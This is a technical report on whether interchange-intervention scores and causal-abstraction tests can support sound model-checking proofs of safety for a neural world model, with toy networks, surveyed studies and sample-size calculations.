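A score also gives no guarantee about latent states outside the sample. Méloux and colleagues compiled small transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and paired them with a false description that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. In a list of ℓ different numbers, this happens with probability 1/ℓ, and the number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to ℓ. More generally, detecting an error that affects a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions.

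Testing an abstraction by swapping parts of two latent states may produce states that no rollout reaches. If the abstraction fails only on those states, it still supports a valid proof.

The tests also don't specify how to compute α. Erik and co-authors regard this as a practical advantage, since writing down such maps takes a lot of work. A model checker, however, needs the map. DAS finds a subspace but doesn't supply the map, and in the worst case no practical map exists. Erik and co-authors give the example of an activation that stores a variable in a scrambled form that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

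### Two small networks

The next argument is original to this report, not a published result. It uses two networks small enough to check by hand to show that causal use of a variable is neither sufficient nor necessary for soundness.

The delayed-bit network has a latent state (p, q) made of two bits, and it outputs p. At each step, p takes the current value of q, and q stays the same. Suppose the high-level model has one variable P that determines the output, and we match P with p. Swapping p then changes the output exactly as the high-level model predicts for all 16 pairs of base and source latent states, so IIA is 100%.

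But p has no closure, since the next p is 0 from (0, 0) and 1 from (0, 1). Suppose rollouts can start in either state and an output of 1 is unsafe. If the builder of the abstract model assumes that P keeps its value, the model checker reports that the output never becomes 1. However, the network outputs 1 one step after starting from (0, 1). A sound model with P alone must include the transition from 0 to 1, so the model checker cannot use it to prove that rollouts from (0, 0) are safe, although they are. Tracking both bits solves the problem because q is an ancestor of the later outputs, as the velocities are of the later rewards in CartPole. Comparing outputs one step after the swap would have revealed the mistake, since only 8 of the 16 pairs pass that test.

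The copying network stores the same information twice. Its latent state is (s, c), where each can be 0, 1 or 2. The update function reads only s. It turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, leaves 2 as it is, and writes the result into both s and c. Rollouts start from (0, 0), the output is s, and 2 is the unsafe value.

The high-level variable can also be matched with c, the copy that the network never reads. Swapping c has no effect on the output, at this step or any later one. The interchange test therefore passes only if the base and source outputs are already the same, which holds for 2 of the 4 pairs of reachable latent states, the same score as swapping nothing. But c equals s in every reachable latent state, so the present c determines both the next c and the safety label. With α(s, c) = c, both conditions for soundness hold. The model checker finds that the abstract model alternates between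 0 and 1 without reaching 2, and the same is true of the network.

Erik and co-authors describe a similar disagreement between methods. If a network averages the results of two copies of a circuit, a step-by-step consistency check will often accept an explanation that includes only one copy, while tests that follow the effect of a swap to the output reject it. The rejection is right if the goal is to understand the whole mechanism, but one accurate copy is enough for a proof about rollouts.

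### What do interventions add to a probe?

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. In the copying network, a variable that the network stores but doesn't use supports a valid proof, so the standard objection that probes may find such variables doesn't apply there. Soundness requires the commuting condition only for runs without interventions. The proof is valid if α(zₜ) = sₜ at every step, for every starting point and every permitted sequence of actions. Observation can also refute closure by finding two reachable latent states that have the same coarse values but different next coarse values under the same action.

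Interventions are still useful, mainly as evidence about latent states that nobody has examined. If a network computes its predictions from a variable, errors in that variable tend to produce wrong predictions, which training reduces. Training doesn't correct an unused copy in this way, so the copy could differ from the true state in rare situations, and the ordinary rollouts used to test a probe might not include them. If interventions show that the network uses a variable, there is therefore some reason to expect that the variable will match the true state outside the sample as well, though this doesn't prove it.

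Interventions can also reveal missing variables. A researcher can hold the coarse variables fixed, replace the rest of the latent state and check whether the next coarse values change. In the delayed-bit network, replacing q while keeping p immediately reveals the missing bit. In the copying network, the same test wrongly rejects c, because replacing s alone creates latent states that no rollout reaches, in which s and c differ. A failed test is therefore a reason to look for a second variable or to check whether the altered latent state is reachable.

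A proof that the next label is correct for a whole region of latent states has to bound the effect of everything the update function reads. Knowing which activations matter could also make that calculation much smaller.

A trained network can also have some of these properties without the others. In *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, Yang (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-4B descriptions of containers that actions empty or fill with a colour. For each action, Yang fitted a linear map with a constant term to predict the activations after the action from those before it. At layer 28, a probe read the container's state with 83% accuracy, compared with 21% for a control with random labels, and interventions changed the model's answer. But applying the maps for two actions in a row gave activations far from the actual ones. At layer 4, the maps for single actions fitted better, with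 an average error of 0.30 against 0.52 at layer 28, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1, but interventions had no detectable effect on the answer. Yang concludes that decoding, causal use and closure need separate tests. Yang tested closure on whole activation vectors, so the failure does not rule out a closed set of coarse variables in the same layer.

### Comparing internal states directly

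A more complete test would use an explicit abstraction map and compare internal states as well as outputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) develops such a test using ideas from abstract interpretation. It treats a network as a chain of components and its explanation as a readable program with the same number of components, h₁ to hₙ. After component i, an abstraction map αᵢ translates the network's activations into the program's values, and a concretization map γᵢ translates a value back into activations. In program analysis, concretization normally returns the set of all concrete states that an abstract state stands for. Here γᵢ returns a single representative, which suits tests on samples but not a claim about every concrete state.

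Let Tᵢ(x) be the network's activations after i components on input x, and Hᵢ(x) the program's value at the same point. Each of four axioms must hold for every i with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where x comes from a given distribution of inputs:

1. Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x), so the program, run from the beginning, has reached the value that matches the network's activations.
2. Component equivalence: αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))), so a single component of the program gives the right result when it starts from the network's own previous activations.
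3. Prefix replaceability: the network's final output stays the same if the program computes the first i components and γᵢ translates the result back into activations.
4. Component replaceability: the output also stays the same if the program computes only component i.

For a world model, a component would be one application of the update function. Component equivalence would then be the one-step condition α(f(z, a)) = g(α(z), a), and prefix equivalence would be α(zₜ) = sₜ. Unlike the conditions for soundness, these allow ε to be greater than zero.

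Once exceptions are allowed, agreement between the components no longer guarantees agreement of the whole. The program can be wrong after component i + 1 only if it was already wrong after component i or if component i + 1 introduces an error. The probability of error is at most the sum of these two probabilities, so component equivalence with error rate ε guarantees prefix equivalence only with error rate iε. At 1% per component, the bound reaches 100% after 100 components and guarantees nothing. The same accumulation limits what can be inferred about long rollouts from an average one-step score. For the replaceability axioms, Palumbo and colleagues could derive even this weak bound only under strong assumptions, such as that every component of the network is invertible. If the error is zero on every reachable input, the sum stays at zero, so the derivation of soundness works for rollouts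 of any length.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₃", and solving it means deciding whether some assignment of True and False to the variables satisfies every clause. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

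They found that the first block of the network collects the two parts of each clause. For this block, α compares an activation vector with a stored vector for each possible clause and picks the most similar one, so it gives a value for any activation, as a model checker would require. In the second block, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. This roughly amounts to checking all 32 assignments.

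The researchers described the 34 neurons with two kinds of rules. The simple rules list assignments that activate a neuron. The detailed rules, which they learned as small decision trees, can also include assignments that suppress it. The error rates in the table are percentages, and each is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Part of the network | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
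|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.004 | 0.004 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Neurons, detailed rules | 18.2 | 18.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Neurons, simple rules | 30.9 | 30.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Output, with detailed rules | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Output, with simple rules | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The simple rules preserve the output better than the detailed ones, but they get the internal state wrong on almost a third of formulas. Choosing between the two descriptions by outputs alone would therefore select the one with the worse states. This may be harmless for a classifier that stops after one answer, but a world model uses its internal state to compute the next step.

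The replaceability figures also depend on a favourable choice of γ, which translates the program's values back into neuron activations. A neuron counts as active above 0.5, but the researchers set active neurons to 2. With 0.5 instead, the replacement changed the output for about 25% of formulas under the detailed rules and 13.5% under the simple ones.

The figure of 0.004% for the first block means that no mismatch occurred in the test set, ignoring the order of the two parts of a clause. This result applies only to randomly drawn formulas. For one part of the explanation, Palumbo and colleagues also calculated from the weights how the first block must distribute its attention on any formula. In every clause but the first, most of the attention has to stay within the clause. This bound covers untested inputs too, but it is far from a proof that the whole explanation is correct.

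To test how errors spread, the researchers replaced each clause in the program's first result with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this changes at least one clause in almost 10% of formulas. The component equivalence scores of the later parts did not change, because those tests always start from the network's own activations. Under the detailed rules, the prefix equivalence error rate rose from 18.2% to 21.2% at the neurons and from 1.3% to 3.2% at the output. The error is smaller at the output because many patterns of active neurons lead to the same answer. Errors can therefore shrink or accumulate as they pass through a network, and component scores alone don't show which will happen.

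The second study examined a network from earlier work by Nanda and colleagues. The network adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to the published explanation, it represents a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them into sines and cosines for a + b, and selects the answer c that maximizes the sum of the cosines of the differences between a + b and c. Nanda and colleagues had presented evidence similar to the two component axioms but none for the prefix axioms. Palumbo and colleagues checked all four axioms and found no mismatches, with an upper bound on the error of 0.03%.

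That result depends on how Palumbo and colleagues divided continuous values into discrete ones. For the middle component, they counted two values as equal if both had the same effect on everything downstream, in the program and in the network. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the equivalence axioms failed on every input. Grouping values by their later effects resembles bisimulation and is a sensible way to look for coarse variables. But it also makes the test easier to pass, and they acknowledge that such groupings limit how well the equivalence axioms can validate the network's internal behaviour.

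## What does a high interchange score guarantee about safety?

The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues allow a stated rate of exceptions, and so does an interchange score. At an IIA of 99%, one tested swap in a hundred failed. Soundness allows no exceptions. If G(s, a) is the set of next states that the abstract model permits from state s under action a, the two claims are:

- IIA is at least 1 − ε if, for base and source inputs from a chosen distribution, the outputs agree after the swap with probability at least 1 − ε.
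- The transitions of the abstract model are sound if, for every reachable latent state z and every permitted action a, the set G(α(z), a) contains α(f(z, a)).

An IIA score is an average over a distribution of inputs that a researcher chooses, so rare inputs have little effect on it. Soundness does not depend on a distribution, so a latent state that occurs in one rollout per billion matters as much as one that occurs in every rollout.

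### When an average rules out every failure

An average score can rule out failures if the tests cover every case. The handmade equality network has 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. If all pairs are equally likely, one failure lowers the score to 6,560/6,561, or about 99.985%, so a higher score is possible only if no pair fails.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) proves a more general result for decision problems with finitely many states. The error in the worst state is at most the average error divided by the probability of the least likely state. If all states are equally likely, this bound equals the average error times the number of states. Rosas adds that an average limits the worst case only if the distribution gives enough weight to every state where the error may be large.

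The cart's network has far too many states for this to help. Its latent state consists of 192 numbers with 32 bits each, so it has 2⁶¹⁴⁴ possible values. Even if rollouts reached only a billion of these, all equally often, a failure in one would raise the average error by one in a billion. A researcher would have to know the average error to that precision to rule out the failure.

### How theories of approximate abstraction measure error

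Exact abstractions are rare, so several groups have defined measures of how far a high-level model is from being exact. The measures differ mainly in where they take a maximum and where they take an average.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures the distance between the two sides of the commuting condition and takes the maximum over all permitted interventions and all background conditions. This maximum is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact.

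For one step of the cart, the background condition is the latent state before the step. If the distance is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, the measure is 0 when the high-level model is right everywhere and 1 if it is wrong anywhere. This measure is the closest to soundness, but it is stricter in one respect because it also counts mismatches that only harmless extra transitions would repair.

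In the same paper, Beckers and colleagues define milder versions for models with random background conditions. One averages over these conditions but still takes the maximum over interventions. Another also averages over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. In their example, someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is unlikely to do that. They argue that excluding rare boundary cases is often the whole point of an abstraction. That is sensible for the physics of gases, but in a safety proof the rare boundary case may be the crash that the proof is meant to rule out.

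They also define the probability that the error exceeds a threshold. If an engineer chooses a distance that is large only when the high-level model overlooks a collision, this measure ignores harmless confusions but still permits a small probability of overlooking a collision.

The choice between maximum and average error can matter even in simple arithmetic. Geiger and colleagues consider a high-level model that adds two numbers in multiples of ten, and calculate an average error of 4.5. The model drops the carry, so if all last digits are equally likely, 55% of the sums are right and 45% have the maximum error of 10.

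Taking the maximum error over interventions can also miss rare failures. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) takes this maximum, but it measures the error for each intervention as the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions over outcomes. With base-2 logarithms, this distance runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that braking from (near, fast) leads to (contact, fast) in one latent state out of 10,000 and to (near, slow) in the rest, while the high-level model always predicts (near, slow). The distance is then about 0.007, even though the high-level model rules out the crash.

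They also point out that a low error can be worthless. In their example about smoking and health, one abstraction has an error of about 0.385, while a model with a single variable has an error of zero because it makes no causal predictions that could be wrong. They therefore add measures of lost information. The six-state cart model with all 72 transitions has the same defect as the single-variable model, since it rules out no transitions.

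*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) averages over interventions but takes the worst distribution of background conditions within a limited distance of the observed one. The distance reflects how much probability has to move and how far. This protects against moderate changes in conditions, such as a cart that starts a little faster than in the data.

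Beckers and Halpern's uniform abstraction requires agreement for every distribution. This includes distributions that put all their weight on a single latent state, so in a deterministic network the condition amounts to checking each state separately, as soundness requires. Felekis and colleagues consider such an abstraction computationally infeasible to learn because it would need data from infinitely many environments.

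| Measure | Across background conditions | Across interventions |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | average | average |
| Beckers and colleagues, deterministic | maximum | maximum |
| Beckers and colleagues, probabilistic | average | maximum |
| Zennaro and colleagues | distance between distributions | maximum |
| Felekis and colleagues | worst distribution near the observed one | average |

Even an abstraction with zero error can have the wrong labels. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop et al., 2024) studies two models of the same decision problem at different levels of detail. Its error measure, together with a term for how much the abstraction changes the rewards, bounds the difference in expected reward between an action and its abstract counterpart. But the best action in the detailed model may not be the best in the abstract one, even if the abstraction is exact. In one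 of the paper's counterexamples, the abstraction swaps the labels of both the treatments and the outcomes and still passes every comparison. Similarly, if α and the cart's high-level model both swapped "slow" and "fast", no test of agreement would detect it, but the rule "never in contact while fast" would then forbid gentle contact and permit crashes.

### One missing transition

Suppose again that braking can take the cart from (near, fast) directly to (contact, fast), this time in one in 10,000 of the latent states that rollouts visit. Two engineers build abstract models and test them on ordinary steps of the network, counting a step as a match if the abstract model permits the network's next label.

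Model A contains every transition the network makes except the one into the crash. It matches 99.99% of steps. The model checker finds no path to (contact, fast) and reports that the property holds.

Model B contains the crash but lacks the transition from (far, fast) to (far, slow), which occurs when friction slows a coasting cart. The network makes this transition in 2% of the visited latent states, so Model B matches 98% of steps. The model checker follows the path from (far, fast) through (near, fast) to (contact, fast) and reports a counterexample, so the model with the lower score gives the right answer. Neither model is sound, but the effect of a missing transition depends on where it lies in the graph, and an average reflects only how often it occurs.

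An interchange test that compared next labels would have the same weakness. If the altered latent states land in the flawed region once in 10,000 tests on average, adding or removing the crash transition changes the expected score by 0.01 percentage points. With 10,000 tests and a score near 98%, the standard error from sampling alone is 0.14 percentage points, which is 14 times as large. There is also a 37% chance that none of the tests reaches the region.

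Failures can also be concentrated in certain inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of inputs within which almost all swaps succeed. They drew a graph with one point per input, connected two inputs if swaps in both directions gave the predicted results, and searched for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were connected.

In one of their tests, the language model Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24% of the pairs in the graph were connected. Swaps worked for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in between. The model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, so this difference was not visible in its answers.

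In another test, a small language model evaluated the formula "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃". A subspace that the researchers had matched to the final answer scored 78% but seemed to track only o₃. Swaps worked when "o₁ and o₂" had the same value on both inputs and mostly failed when it did not. The failures suggested that the high-level model was missing a variable.

For a world model, such a map of failures would be more useful than the score. If all the mismatches involved latent states where the cart is far from the wall, an engineer could add transitions there and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If they involved states where the cart is braking close to the wall, even a score of 99% would not be reassuring about safety. However, Li and colleagues also work from samples, and up to 2% of the pairs in their groups may fail, so the map can guide a proof but can't replace one.

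### From one step to a whole rollout

IIA and per-step transition error measure different things, and one can be good when the other is bad. In the delayed-bit network, IIA was 100%, but an abstract model in which P keeps its value predicts the wrong next state for two of the four latent states. In the copying network, the unused copy had a poor IIA but a per-step error of zero.

A researcher therefore needs to measure the per-step error separately, which requires no swaps. The researcher runs ordinary rollouts, labels each latent state and its successor with α, and counts the steps that the abstract model does not permit. Let ε be the fraction of such steps.

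Even a small per-step mismatch rate ε adds up quickly over a rollout. If ε is 2% and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one mismatch within 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An abstraction can therefore score well on single steps and still fail to match the world model in most complete rollouts.

Errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent. If the abstract model leaves out brake temperature, a cart with hot brakes may cause mismatches at one step after another, while a cart with cool brakes causes none. With the same 2% average, the share of 50-step rollouts that contain a mismatch could range from 2%, if those rollouts have a mismatch at every step, to 100%, if each rollout has exactly one. The sum bound from the component axioms, Tε for T steps, holds in every case, provided that ε is the average over the latent states that rollouts visit during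 those steps.

A bound on the share of rollouts that contain a mismatch gives a weaker guarantee than soundness. Suppose that at most a share δ of rollouts contains a mismatch within T steps, that the abstract model includes every initial state, and that the model checker has proved the property. Every rollout without a mismatch follows a path in the abstract model and so satisfies the property for those T steps, which means that at most a share δ of rollouts can violate it in that time.

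Reinforcement learning has a similar calculation, but with discounting. Rosas shows that the error in estimated long-term reward is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, where each further step multiplies the value of a reward by γ. With γ = 0.99, the error is at most 100 times that sum, however long the rollout. A safety property has no discount, since a crash at step 1,000 is as bad as one at step 1. The bound also uses the worst-case abstraction error, but the paper's method minimizes an average because the worst case often takes a lot of computation to find.

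### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose an engineer wants the chance of a mismatch within 1,000 steps to be at most one in a million. By the sum bound, a per-step error of 10⁻⁹ is enough, and independence hardly changes this figure. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of n independent tests without a failure would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below ε, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

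n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

For ε = 10⁻⁹, that means about 3 billion tests without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion.

| Allowed chance of a mismatch | Steps | Per-step error | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

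Whether this is practical depends on how fast the network runs. At a million steps per second, 3 billion steps take 50 minutes, but at 100 steps per second they take almost a year. Méloux and colleagues report that their causal abstraction error can converge with as few as 30 sampled interventions. That may be enough to tell a valid description from a badly wrong one, but 30 tests without a failure only rule out error rates above roughly 10%, with 95% confidence.

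Testing whole rollouts takes just as many steps. To bound the share of rollouts with a mismatch at one in a million, an engineer needs about 3 million rollouts without a mismatch, which at 1,000 steps each is again 3 billion steps. The advantage is that the bound holds however errors within a rollout depend on each other, as long as the rollouts are independent.

The same 3 million rollouts could test the safety property directly. If none of them contained a crash, the engineer could conclude with the same confidence that fewer than one rollout in a million crashes, without any coarse variables or model checker. An abstract model supported only by statistical tests is therefore of little use for checking a single property. It could still save work if engineers want to check many properties of the same coarse variables, because they would need only one set of tests.

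The result also applies only to the distribution that supplied the rollouts, and a new controller may visit other latent states. A planner that searches for actions with good predicted outcomes may even steer toward latent states where the network's predictions are unusual. Proofs that cover whole regions of latent states don't depend on that distribution. Models with intervals of transition probabilities can account for a measured error.

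### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Most interchange scores are reported without their statistical uncertainty. Researchers often look at the results during an experiment, stop when the score seems stable, or test more of the cases that look suspicious. These practices make ordinary confidence intervals invalid. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a method that remains valid under them.

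The researcher begins by declaring the quantity to estimate, the estimand. It is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution D of inputs and a stated distribution Π of interventions:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π.

For an abstraction, Y can be 1 if the outputs disagree and 0 if they agree. The fidelity F = 1 − θ is then the IIA for those distributions.

The method gives a confidence sequence, which is a new confidence interval after each test. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop testing at any time. The simplest version divides the 5% error probability among all sample sizes, giving most of it to the early ones. After 5,000 tests, its interval extends 0.046 to either side of the estimate, compared with 0.019 if the researcher had fixed the sample size in advance.

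A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the average, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that value on each test in turn. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval consists of the values for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. In Asiaee's experiments, this method reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

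The method also allows a search for failures, with part of the sample drawn from Π and the rest from a second distribution that favours interventions suspected of revealing them. Weighting each result corrects for how it was found, so the estimate still applies to Π. In a comparison on a few random seeds, such searches did not reduce the number of tests needed. Plain sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that a poor abstraction scored below 0.70, while a search guided by earlier failures needed 118. To certify a good abstraction at 0.90, plain sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests and the guided search needed 3,800.

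If the search finds a crash that is extremely rare under Π, the correction makes its contribution to the average correspondingly small. That is right for estimating an average, but the crash is still a counterexample to soundness, and no further tests are needed to disprove it.

The first experiments used a network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each abstraction was a smaller version of this network that kept between 64 and 256 of the 512 units in the second hidden layer, which is very different from a finite model with a few coarse variables. For each test, Asiaee took two images, swapped the value of each kept unit with probability p, and compared the digits that the two networks predicted.

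The best result came from keeping the 256 units whose activations varied most. With p = 0.1, which swaps about 26 of these units, the fidelity was 0.990. The betting method certified that it was above 0.90 after 64 tests, while the simpler version needed 1,141. With p = 0.5, which swaps about 128 units, the fidelity of the same abstraction was 0.689, and no reduced network came near 0.90. The two figures measure fidelity under different sets of interventions, so neither is the true fidelity of the abstraction.

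It isn't clear that either figure is relevant to a proof about rollouts. Mixing half the units from one image with half from another may well give activations that no image produces, so the low score could come from states that don't matter for soundness. The high score, in turn, is little evidence about rare states that rollouts do reach. The choice of measure also mattered in a further test with p = 0.5, where the fidelity was 0.674 when Asiaee compared only the predicted digits and 0.578 with a measure that also compared the probabilities. With p at 0.2 or below, the data showed no difference between the measures.

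The second set of experiments tested GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified attention heads (components that move information between words) that are important for this task. Asiaee ran the model on altered prompts and restored the original activations of 3 to 13 of these heads. The score measured how much of the model's original preference for the right name this recovered, as a fraction limited to values between 0 and 1.

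The average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. For 13 heads, the betting method certified a value above 0.95 after 357 tests. These results show that the heads strongly affect the answer, but not that they form a complete model of how the network finds it. A mean of 0.97 is also compatible with full recovery on 97% of prompts and none on the other 3%.

Engineers could apply the same method to a world model by letting Y record whether a step violates the abstract model, using latent states from ordinary rollouts without swaps. The certificate would then bound the per-step error, which matters more for safety than IIA. Certifying very small errors would still take many tests. The simple fixed-size interval would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ tests to reach a precision of 10⁻⁹. The betting method, with the limit on bets that Asiaee uses, would need at least 6 billion failure-free tests. That is twice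 as many as a test with a fixed sample size would need, but the betting method lets engineers stop early.

A certificate covers the average of a declared score under declared distributions, and it holds regardless of when the researcher stops sampling. It gives no bound for a particular latent state or for a distribution the researcher didn't declare. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a score reliably from determining whether the abstraction captures the network's causal structure. The method addresses only the estimate, so a researcher could certify an IIA of 99% for a high-level model whose variables the network does not use.

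## Can the score be high when the network does not use the proposed states?

A network can pass every interchange test for a variable it does not use. The alignment map translates activations into coordinates a researcher can swap, and a flexible enough map can perform the high-level model's computation itself. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that also solves the task, regardless of how the network solves it.

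### Why any algorithm fits

The theorem concerns input-restricted distributed abstractions, the kind that researchers usually test. It lets the alignment map be any invertible function within each layer. The assumptions are:

1. The inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
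4. The network is deep and wide enough to give every high-level variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1 if activations are exact real numbers. The third assumption may fail for language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

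To see how the proof works, suppose a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and correctly reports whether they are the same. The high-level model stores x₁ in a variable V and then compares V with x₂. The network may not compute its answer this way. The alignment map gives each of the four inputs a code number and writes that number into two coordinates, so that (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), (0, 1) becomes (2, 2), (1, 0) becomes (3, 3) and (1, 1) becomes (4, 4). The hypothesis matches V with the first coordinate, which reveals x₁.

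With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 2). No input produces this pair, so the map's builder can choose which activation vector it stands for. In the high-level model, V is now 1 and x₂ is still 1, so the answer should be "same". The builder therefore picks any unused activation vector for which the network outputs "same". Doing this for all 12 mixed pairs gives an IIA of 100%, because the map itself now contains the correct answers.

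The general proof does this for infinitely many inputs. The activations that occur are countable, but the activations that lead to a given answer fill a continuous region, so some are always unused. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They stress that the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

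### Networks with random weights

Their experiments show that learning such maps is often possible. They compared rotations with non-linear alignment maps, which were small reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, the most complex maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained each network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task was to evaluate "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two input vectors are equal. One algorithm stores the values of the two brackets. The other stores b and "a or c", and gives the same answers. For a network trained to store the two brackets, rotations gave the right algorithm a nearly perfect score and the wrong one about 75%. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.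 The same happened with a network trained to use the second algorithm.

They also tested Pythia, a family of openly released language models, on the name-completion task that Asiaee used with GPT-2. The high-level variable records whether the first or second person named is the giver. Of the four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. The scores of rotations followed the model's performance much more closely.

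These untrained models break the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. No invertible map can make the abstraction exact for a network that gets the task wrong, because swapping an input with itself leaves the wrong answer unchanged. Including enough pairs of identical inputs, or reporting the network's accuracy, would reveal the problem. Neither would help with a network that solves the task differently from the high-level model.

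A harder test of generalisation helps more. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the names were entirely new, Sutter and colleagues found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, while for the trained one, non-linear maps still scored 100% and rotations did reasonably well. The untrained model's map had apparently depended on particular names. Some matches also failed because the map was too small. Under the hypothesis that the equality network stores a copy of its first input, a non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but did not exceed 55% on 1.28 million.

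### How much freedom should the map have?

Sutter and colleagues call the choice between these maps the non-linear representation dilemma. Rotations can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but with unrestricted maps almost any hypothesis fits. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers using probes had the same problem. Their proposals included measuring how well a probe can memorise and penalising probes with longer descriptions, but none solved it.

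It isn't clear how much a restriction to linear maps would miss. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. They hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of maps. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had already argued that loose definitions of implementation are trivial, because they would count almost any physical system as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard think such questions are best pursued by studying generalisation and prediction, which fits the result with the new names.

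### Illusions with linear maps

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't remove the problem completely. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap changes the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Consider a latent state with three numbers, u, v and w. The number w is 1 if there is an obstacle ahead and 0 otherwise. The number u encodes the same information as 1 or −1, but the network never uses it. The number v is 0 on every input. The network predicts braking if v + w is above 0.5. Swapping u alone has no effect, as with the unused copy in the copying network. But suppose a researcher rotates u and v by 45 degrees and swaps the coordinate (u + v)/√2.

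| Base | Source | u, v, w after the swap | v + w | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | obstacle | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | brake |
| obstacle | clear | 0, −1, 1 | 0 | no braking |

Both results match the high-level model's predictions, and swaps between two clear states or two obstacle states change nothing. IIA is therefore 100%, even though the coordinate plays no part in ordinary predictions, where v is always 0 and nothing uses u.

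Wu and colleagues replied to the original criticism in the year it was published, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their reply. They argued that a genuine variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction does not by itself make an intervention misleading. This is a fair objection to ruling out all such directions, but researchers can't use it to determine whether a particular match is genuine.

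*Parasite Features* also shows that the pathway need not be dormant. It is enough for one direction to separate the inputs into two groups and another to steer the output. An invertible linear map can connect the two directions, so that swapping between the groups moves the output, even if the network never links them. The proof needs the groups to be compact because the map also magnifies differences within each group, and these must stay too small to change the output. For example, if the groups are at least 2 units apart and the output may need a shift of up to 6 units, the map has to triple all these differences.

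To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a map on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, so that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. No competent English speaker would make this connection. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates, and it had a strong effect on the verb. In this case, the model's ordinary behaviour refutes the hypothesis that gender determines the verb's number, since the model does not write "the woman next to the counter are".

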